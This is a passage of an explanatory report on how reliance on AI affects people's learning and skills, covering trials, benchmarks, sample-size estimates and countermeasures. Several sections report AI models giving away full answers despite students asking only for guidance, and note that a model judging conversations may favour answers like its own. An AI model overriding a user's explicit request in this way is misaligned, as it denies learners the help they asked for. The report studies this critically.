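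To measure these effects, Fan proposes a study in which students would agree to share their AI conversations and take tests without AI on the same topics, immediately and after a delay. The tests would include some unfamiliar problems. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would require thousands of students. The study could show whether students who delegate more learn less, but not whether delegating is the cause. To find out, Fan would randomly assign students to versions of the same AI that give answers, give hints, or comment on the student's own attempt.

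Some companies already offer learning modes meant to guide students instead of just answering them. Fan found no public study up to mid-2026 of whether people learn more with any of these modes, though the search wasn't systematic and may have missed one. The modes are an obvious place to start testing for such effects.

### What people take away from working with AI

A test without AI can also miss important changes if it produces only one score. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, propose measuring *residual human states*. These are the skills, habits, biases and levels of confidence that a person takes into the next task after working with AI. In simplified notation, the effect on any one of them at time t is

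X_t(after working with AI) − X_t(after the alternative).

The alternative might be working without AI or with a different kind of AI help. The framework is essentially a removal test with a control group, but it requires researchers to measure several things and say how long after the AI use they measured them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues apply it to four earlier experiments they chose as illustrations, so the results don't show how common such effects are.

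In one experiment, Vicente and colleagues gave 86 medical students a diagnostic task, and some of them received advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right on most cases but always wrong on one difficult type. When the students later worked alone, those who had received the advice got 26% of that type wrong, compared with 1% for those who had not. On the other cases, the advised students made slightly fewer errors than the control group (about 0% against 2%). They had learned the AI's mistake along with its correct answers, and a later test without the difficult type would have made the AI look harmless.

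Another experiment shows how a test can make people look more skilled than they are. Cabitza and Vicente gave medical students different kinds of AI support while they practised diagnosis, then tested them without AI. On cases that followed a hidden rule, students who had been told after each practice case whether they and the AI were right scored 56%, while those who had received only the AI's advice scored 48%. But the correct answer to all these cases was "positive", so students could have scored higher just by answering "positive" more often. The students with feedback did worse on the more familiar cases, and overall accuracy was about the same in all the groups.

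Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed the Turkish trial in which students did worse on a mathematics exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot. The trial's researchers had assigned whole classrooms, and with only 44 of them, standard methods can make results look too certain. With a stricter method, the 95% confidence interval for the exam effect ran from 12.4 points lower to 1.5 points higher, out of 100. The best estimate hasn't changed, but this interval is wider than the published one, so the trial is weaker evidence of harm. The chatbot's benefit during practice remained clear.

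The fourth experiment shows why researchers need to keep following the control group. Corbett and Tangen recruited 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. Some talked to an AI that argued against it, while others had a neutral conversation with an AI. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the first group, on a 100-point scale. Two months later the gap was only 20.8 points, mostly because belief had fallen by 9.8 points in the neutral group without any correction. Belief had risen by just 6.0 points in the group that heard the arguments, so less of the benefit had worn off than the narrower gap suggests.

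### Testing how the AI behaves

Researchers can also test whether an AI system behaves like a good teacher, which is much faster than waiting for its users to change. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested when AI models step in to help and how much they reveal. One AI model played a student working through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Another played the teacher, reading the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or send one message, and after a message the student tried to finish the problem.

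The four teacher models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, they stepped in on 90% of problems, after reading only 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. When the teachers were given the whole attempt and whether the answer was right, they stepped in on 54% of problems and almost never interrupted a student who would have succeeded.

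Frequent help was partly reasonable, since the student got only 43% of the problems right by itself. The teachers' messages turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. But the models stepped in early and often even when Teo and colleagues told them to intervene only if truly necessary.

Fifty people recruited online also played the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Those who saw the reasoning piece by piece, as the models did, stepped in on 74% of the teasers, after reading about three-quarters of the attempt. The models stepped in on 94% of the same teasers, after reading about a quarter. The models' messages revealed the full solution 14.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for people. The participants weren't trained teachers, so the comparison shows that the models help more than ordinary people do, but it doesn't show how much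 help is best.

The experiment provides very little evidence about learning. Teo and colleagues gave the simulated student a related problem together with a record of the earlier one, including the teacher's message. This didn't reliably improve its answers, but a record of the student's own unaided attempt made no reliable difference either, so the test may be unable to distinguish good teaching from bad. The simulated student also doesn't get bored, lose confidence or forget. Its abilities are fixed, and the record only gives it more text to read. A child who gets the answer too early may stop trying on the next problem, and this experiment can't detect that.

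Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark includes 500 messages from simulated students who ask for guidance but not the answer. Each response starts with ten points and loses seven for giving the answer away and four for asking no guiding questions. The 25 models averaged 33.5%, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62.0%. Models typically explained the steps and then stated the answer, despite the request. But the benchmark scores only one reply, so a model gets no credit for good teaching later in a conversation.

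Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested ten models on 809 criteria in conversations of up to six turns. Simulated teenagers and adults pressed the models to behave badly. One user, for example, wanted the AI to choose a course for them and stressed that the deadline was close. Of the 14 areas tested, the models did worst on learning and skill development, where they showed the desired behaviour in 45.9% of conversations and avoided the undesired behaviour in only 16.3%.

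The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so these figures don't show how often the models fail with real people. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the ten AI models tested, judged the conversations. It and another version of GPT-5.6 had the two highest overall scores for desired behaviour. It may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own, although most of the experts who checked a sample agreed with it in 83.3% of cases.

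*ComBodied Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes judging agents by whether repeated help leaves people more or less able to act alone. Such a test would also require real people and a lot of time.

Tests of AI behaviour would be most useful combined with a few long trials. If trials found that people keep a skill when an agent asks for their plan before showing its own, testers could check every new agent for that behaviour within days. Without such trials, a benchmark can show that an AI often gives answers away, but not how much this affects the user.

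### Why surveys can't show what causes what

Surveys are quicker than trials and involve real people, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in their results. In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed and interviewed 666 people about their AI use and critical thinking. People who used AI more tended to do worse on critical thinking. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the link was strongest among the youngest users, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of it.

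AI use may have weakened these people's thinking. But people who find critical thinking difficult may also choose to use AI more, which could produce the same result even if AI had no effect. Suppose 100 people score 40 on a thinking test and another 100 score 60. If 60 people from the lower-scoring group and 30 from the higher-scoring group become heavy AI users, the heavy users will average 46.7 and everyone else 52.7. The survey would show a six-point gap even though using AI had not changed anyone's score.

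People who are weaker at a task have more reason to hand it over, so a link between offloading and weaker skill may not mean that offloading caused the weakness. The result for younger people is uncertain for the same reason, and also because they may differ from older people in education and experience.

*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that much of the research in this area surveys people only once and relies on self-reports. *PAUSE* points out that someone whose critical thinking has declined may also have become worse at noticing the decline. On its own questionnaire, a person who deliberately brings in AI early to support their own thinking may give the same answers as someone who lets AI do the thinking for them.

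Other studies of this kind suggest the opposite. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 medical students through a year of supervised training. Students who took part more in AI-assisted diagnosis improved more in critical thinking. The study tested the same students three times, which is better than a single survey, but keen students may have both used the system more and learned more from everything else. Neither this result nor Gerlich's is strong enough to prove whether AI helps or does harm.

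### How many doctors a good study would need

To test whether long-term reliance on AI changes skill, researchers could randomly assign experienced doctors to perform colonoscopies with or without an AI detector for six months. Both groups would then work without it, and the researchers would compare the share of colonoscopies in which each group finds at least one adenoma. Colonoscopy is a useful example because Budzyń and colleagues' figures from Poland give a plausible effect to look for.

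The first step is to work out how many colonoscopies this requires. Let p₁ be the detection rate in the group that never had AI and p₂ the rate in the group that did. The number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the calculation is

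n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.06² ≈ 820.

This would be enough if every colonoscopy were independent. But some doctors find more adenomas than others, so two procedures by the same doctor tell researchers less than two by different doctors. If each doctor performs 40 procedures and the correlation between results from the same doctor is 0.02, the number must rise by a factor of

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.78.

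Each group then needs about 820 × 1.78 ≈ 1,460 procedures. At 40 procedures per doctor, that is 37 doctors in each group, or 74 in total. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Detection rates to compare | Correlation within a doctor | Procedures per doctor | Doctors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% and 22.4% | 0.02 | 40 | 37 |
| 28.4% and 22.4% | 0.04 | 40 | 53 |
| 28.4% and 22.4% | 0.02 | 100 | 25 |
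| 28.4% and 26.4% | 0.02 | 40 | About 350 |

Adding procedures helps much less than adding doctors. With a correlation of 0.02, the study would need at least 17 doctors in each group even if each performed thousands of colonoscopies. Probably no single trial could detect a fall of two points, which would also be compatible with the results from Poland and Norway. Measuring every doctor's detection rate before the trial would somewhat reduce the number of doctors needed, because researchers could then allow for initial differences.

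The same method would work for engineers, with planted faults in place of adenomas. Some should be faults that the agent usually misses, since the experiment with medical students suggests that people can come to miss the same things as an AI. Testing both groups again after several weeks without AI would help distinguish a lapse of attention from a lost skill.

### Drop-out, new models and the ethics of withholding AI

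If 15% of the doctors leave the trial, the researchers need to recruit 44 per group to finish with 37. Recruiting more doctors won't correct the result if those who have come to depend on the detector are the ones who leave. They may be the least willing to work without it, and losing them would make AI look safer than it is. The researchers should try to test everyone, including people who stopped using the AI, and compare the groups as originally assigned. They should also report how the result would change if the missing doctors had done badly. Uneven drop-out is a realistic concern, since in Corbett and Tangen's experiment 80% of the neutral group answered after two months, compared with 88% of the group that heard the AI's arguments.

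A hospital could keep the same version of a detector for six months, but few software companies would go that long without updating an agent. If the company updates the agent during the study, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a series of versions. Researchers could record each update and start new groups of engineers at different times, randomly assigning people within each group. They could also study a feature that is likely to outlast any one model, such as whether the engineer or the agent proposes the first plan. Those results could still become outdated, because people may respond differently to a plan from a much better agent.

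The ethical difficulty is greatest in medicine. AI polyp detectors raised detection in randomised trials, so patients of doctors who work without one could be worse off. Researchers could limit this by working with hospitals that can't yet afford detectors for everyone and randomly choosing which doctors get them first. During the final test, a second clinician could watch the detector's output and point out any missed polyps before the examination ends, but the study would count only the polyps the doctor found alone. Doctors might search less carefully knowing a colleague was ready to help, but this would apply to both groups.

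The people being tested need protection too. Fan recommends that students give meaningful consent, be able to refuse without losing marks, and never have their results passed to the teachers who grade them. An engineer would need similar assurances from her employer. If a poor score without the agent could keep her from being promoted, she would have good reason to refuse the test or practise for it in secret. Either would prevent the study from measuring how ordinary work with the agent had affected her skill.

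## Which countermeasures work and what they cost

Many countermeasures try to get people to practise some of the time without AI, to keep up their skills. Others try to keep people thinking while they use it. Very few trials have tested whether either kind leaves people better at working alone.

| What goes wrong | Countermeasure | Evidence on later unaided skill | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept an answer without thinking | Deciding first, or another forced pause | One trial, after about eight days, found no benefit | Time and irritation at each decision |
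| The AI does the practice | Hints in place of answers, or help with asking for them | One small trial found a benefit after a week | Slower work, and material to prepare for each subject |
| Skill fades through disuse | Regular work without AI | Indirect, mostly from pilots | The time the AI would have saved |
| Supervisors stop looking closely | Rotation, planted errors, records of colleagues' decisions | Indirect and mixed, from colonoscopy | Staff time and more surveillance |
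| Nobody notices the loss | Assessment without AI | It measures the skill but may not improve it | Examiners' time |

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If a dosimetrist must sketch a treatment plan before opening the AI's draft, she has to frame the case herself and can then compare the draft with her own sketch. Researchers call this kind of requirement a *cognitive forcing function*. Other versions delay the AI's answer or make the person answer questions about it.

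The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), forced pauses in that test reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people often found the most effective pauses frustrating or cumbersome. De Jong notes that the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

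Newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three kinds of forced pause tested reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. De Jong's earlier experiment may help explain such failures, because people used the pause to reason when they felt able to solve the problem and otherwise followed the AI. Pauses may therefore be least useful to people who know little about the task.

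Ghosh and colleagues tested forced questions on work closer to an agent's. They had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft, which sometimes contained planted errors. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The paper still concludes that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but in its adjusted analysis the odds of an accurate review were 55% lower in that group than in the control group. The paper doesn't resolve this contradiction, so it gives little reason to add such questions to an agent.

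All of these tests measured decisions made while the AI was available. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) tested what people could do later. The study randomly assigned 552 US adults to practise judging health claims in one of three ways. One group saw the AI's verdict straight away, another had to study the evidence and commit to a judgement before seeing the verdict, and the third worked from sources without AI. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged sixteen new claims with evidence but no AI.

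People who decided before seeing the AI's verdict did no better than those who saw it straight away, and may have done worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The AI was always right, so the trial couldn't test whether deciding first protects people from learning an AI's mistakes. Participants also practised on only ten claims, and a year of deciding first might have a different effect.

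Better explanations might achieve some of the same benefits with less annoyance. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Trattner cites another experiment in which people were better at choosing alone immediately after seeing explanations that contrasted two options instead of defending one.

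### Hints in place of answers

The guided tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial gave hints and avoided the harm done by an ordinary chatbot, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HelpCoach*, tried making students' questions more specific instead. When a student types something vague, such as "I don't know how to do that", the program asks the student to pick the concept they are stuck on, such as loops, and the kind of help they want, such as a hint or a similar example. It stops interrupting once the student's questions are specific enough.

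Jin and colleagues randomly assigned 40 university students to learn a web-programming framework with or without HelpCoach. Both groups had a chatbot and some training in asking for help. On a six-question quiz right after the programming tasks, the two groups' gains did not differ significantly. A week later, the HelpCoach group was still 1.9 points above its starting score, compared with 0.3 points for the other group.

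This is one of the few encouraging results that lasted beyond the session, but it comes from very few people. Only 17 of the 20 students with HelpCoach and 13 of the 20 without it came back. The quiz used the same six questions each time, and none required writing a program alone. It also isn't clear why HelpCoach would work. Its users asked more specific questions, but the chatbot's answers often went beyond what they had asked for, and they received narrowly targeted help no more often than the other group. Jin and colleagues suggest that putting the question into words may itself help people learn.

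The burden on students was modest. HelpCoach interrupted 40% of their questions, and they skipped its advice for 8%. But someone has to list the relevant concepts for every subject, and one participant thought the program was "rather useless" for people who already knew the field.

Another approach is to teach students to reason rather than change the AI. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a trial with more than 1,000 students in which ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning improved students' work on an assignment in different ways. Better work on an assignment doesn't show that students can reason better a month later.

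### Study modes from AI companies

OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025 that asks guiding questions instead of just giving an answer, as Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) reports. Google's Gemini has a similar feature, Guided Learning, and Pearson's *What is Gemini's 'Guided Learning' and ChatGPT's 'Study mode'?* (2026) describes both as designed to slow students down. Study mode launched as a set of written instructions to the ordinary model. OpenAI warned in *Introducing study mode* that this could make the mode behave inconsistently, and said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

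Fan found no public study of whether people learn more with these modes, but OpenAI had published early results of one in March 2026. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Some had study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes, while others used ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, though technical problems had cut into their study time.

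The trial compared study mode with having no AI, so it can't show that study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT. Another experiment suggests that students might get much of the gain without a special mode. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students allowed to use ordinary AI tools scored 63.5% on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, compared with 56.3% for the rest. Their score was about 13% higher, close to OpenAI's figure, although the tests were different. A week later, they were still ahead by 3.9 percentage points, or 0.21 standard deviations.

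It is hard to tell how many people choose these modes. OpenAI's report on its trial gives no figure for ordinary users and notes that even students in the trial used study mode to different extents. Google's *Learners and educators are AI’s new “super users”* mentions a "5% problem", the risk that the benefits reach only the most privileged or motivated learners, but the 5% is not a count of users.

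Defaults could matter more than the quality of study mode. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users it estimates to be 13 to 17 in ChatGPT for Teens, which includes study mode, according to EdSurge's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*. These students don't have to look for study mode, but they still have to choose to use it.

### Regular work without AI

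The most direct remedy for disuse is to keep doing some of the work. The studies of airline pilots fit the idea that recent practice matters, but they compared different pilots rather than testing a practice schedule.

How much practice someone needs depends on how fast the skill fades. In the simple model of lost practice, the share of tasks a person must do alone to hold their skill at level S is

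p = d·S / (g·(1 − S) + d·S).

With the invented rates used earlier (g = 0.10 and d = 0.02 a month), an engineer would have to do 44% of her tasks without her agent to hold her skill at 0.8. If the skill faded ten times more slowly, she would have to do about 7%. If she has 20 tasks a week and the agent saves her an hour on each, she would give up about nine hours of that saving a week in the first case and an hour and a half in the second. A manager can't set a sensible schedule without some idea of how fast the skill fades.

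Unaided practice adds less working time when the AI saves less time. At the hospital that used RadPlan, planning became 15% faster. If staff made one plan in ten by hand at their old speed, the hospital would keep nine-tenths of the time saved. Practice would take longer if staff had already become slower at planning by hand, which is an argument for starting early.

Leaving practice to individuals has had limited success in aviation. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to promote hand-flying when conditions allow but did not require it, and many pilots still avoid hand-flying. Compulsory tests are stronger, but they protect only the skills they cover. The pilots in Ebbatson's study had all just passed a licence check, yet some did notably worse than the rest on a harder manual task.

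Where a mistake could hurt someone, people may have to practice without AI in a simulator or on old cases. Trattner argues against withholding assistance from real high-stakes decisions just to test people. A hospital could instead give a dosimetrist last year's scans and compare her plan with the one actually used. She would have to make the plan herself, because training sessions alone did not preserve skills at the accounting firm.

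### Keeping supervisors alert

People who supervise agents have to stay alert as well as skilled. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, which should help most with approval fatigue, and rotating people between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

Doctors in two colonoscopy studies happened to alternate in this way. Unassisted detection fell at the Polish centres but not at the Japanese one. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to alternate, so rotation is still a reasonable idea that hasn't been properly tested.

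Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor notices. An approval rate can't show this, but judging one person takes many planted errors. An employer that planted one a week in the work each engineer checks would have about 25 results per engineer for each half of the year. A fall in one engineer's detection rate from 80% to 60% would then have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, compared with about 8 for the same fall across a team of ten. Planted errors are therefore more useful for decisions about a team, such as whether it needs more practice or fewer approvals, than for decisions about individuals, such as promotions.

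Employers also need to stop planted faults that nobody catches from reaching customers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. People who know they are being scored may concentrate on finding planted faults and pay less attention to other problems.

Researchers added a display called *Social Transparency* to RadPlan, which showed who had changed similar treatment plans, what they changed, when and why. For example, a clinician might have noted that a foreign patient's visa limited the choice of treatment, information the AI had no access to. Only clinicians could see the records, and they could hide their names. The hospital kept the records separate from performance data.

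Staff told Ehsan and colleagues that the display helped them decide when to trust the AI. Seeing colleagues override the AI reminded some of them that they had been approving plans too quickly, and some said the display sharpened their manual skills. But nobody measured whether the display changed how well they worked without the AI, and some dosimetrists still reported in month nine that they had become slower by hand. A dosimetrist can learn from reading how a colleague corrected a plan, but she gets less practice than if she had made the plan herself.

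Ehsan and colleagues accept that the display couldn't solve the problem alone. They then proposed wider measures, including monthly planning exercises without AI and a second review of some high-risk plans. So far, 17 people in two workshops have discussed how these might work. The workshops show that professionals find the ideas plausible, but they didn't test whether the measures preserve skill.

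### Assessment without AI

Schools and employers can miss a loss of skill if they assess only AI-assisted work. Trattner cites a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After the students adopted AI, their homework scores were higher but their closed-book exam scores were lower. They were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the cause is uncertain.

The prospect of an unaided test may also change how people use AI beforehand. Contractor and Reyes told their students that they would be assessed and that their pay depended on the results. Students who finished early still had to wait. Of the students who used AI, only 9% used it mainly to do the work for them, and access to AI helped the group on average. But in Barcaui's experiment, the later test was a surprise, and students with ChatGPT studied for much less time. The experiments differed in many other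 ways, so researchers would need to vary the warning to find out how much it matters.

Oral exams also take time. Examining 120 students for fifteen minutes each would take 30 hours, not counting preparation or marking. Timed written exams take less time, but the MIT committee feared that relying on them would give students less reason to work through long problems.

### Why people choose the help that teaches less

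Most of these measures slow down help today for a benefit people may not notice. Students in the Turkish trial couldn't tell how much they had learned, and people reported frustration with the most effective forced pauses, which gives them a reason to turn the pauses off. Students can also go back to standard ChatGPT, which its makers admit can serve as an "answer machine", according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers, as FutureEd notes.

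People sometimes don't mind being slowed down. HelpCoach's users generally rated it as helpful and not very distracting, and some were glad that it kept them from just asking for the solution. However, they were paid volunteers and had no imminent deadline.

Employers face a similar choice, because they pay for practice immediately, while the benefit may arrive years later or go to the person's next employer. When a physicist at the RadPlan hospital called for time to practise by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Another said the board wanted productivity to rise by 20%. Developers have little reason to resist this demand for speed. As de Jong points out, a tool that makes people stop and think can lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

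Rules that apply to everyone could help, because an airline doesn't fall behind its competitors by testing its pilots if every airline has to do the same. Professional bodies could likewise require a certain number of cases each year to be handled without AI, though a bad requirement would waste everybody's time.

### How much evidence to require before acting

In a paper on skill-sustaining reliance, De Jong asks how much evidence should justify introducing such measures at work and how much should justify rejecting them, but leaves both questions open. Nearly all the favourable results come from single sessions, and the effect might wear off as people learn to click through the same prompts. De Jong also raises the possibility that the measures do harm. Someone who reflects only when the software prompts them may never form the habit, and would lose both the AI and the prompts if the tool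 were taken away.

A measure that takes little time or money and is easy to reverse should need less evidence. For one important decision a week, a team could write down its own view before opening the AI's plan, and drop the practice if nobody found it useful. Refusing AI to every first-year student would need much stronger evidence, because Contractor and Reyes found that ordinary access can help students learn. A hospital would need a very good reason to withhold a polyp detector, because its patients might be harmed.

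De Jong also asks who should decide whether people must answer before the software does. Novices may benefit from this requirement, while experts may find it tedious and insulting. Software could adapt to each person's ability, but it would then have to judge that ability, and professionals would lose some control over their own development. Occasional unaided tests could give novices and experts a better basis for the decision than the software's guess.

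### When a skill is worth keeping

Some skills aren't worth this trouble. An engineer who practises recalling the exact wording of commands may be using time she could spend learning to design safer systems. Trattner likewise points out that more user effort isn't good in itself.

Under the break-even condition, keeping a skill pays only if people need it often enough, or badly enough, when the AI can't help. A skill is a stronger candidate for regular practice when several of these are true:

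- People will probably have to work without equivalent help, or judge whether the AI is wrong.
- Mistakes are serious or hard to reverse.
- The skill fades quickly, and there won't be time to relearn it when it is needed.
- Practice improves it. Some tasks depend on looking up facts that change every month.
- Other skills depend on it, as later reading does on a child's vocabulary.
- Few other people could step in if the person lost it.
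- The person values being able to do it, even if an employer doesn't.

For an engineer who has to approve the agent's repairs, tracing a fault in a payment system meets most of these conditions. She can leave formatting the fault report to the agent, since that meets hardly any of them, and spend the time on the next fault.
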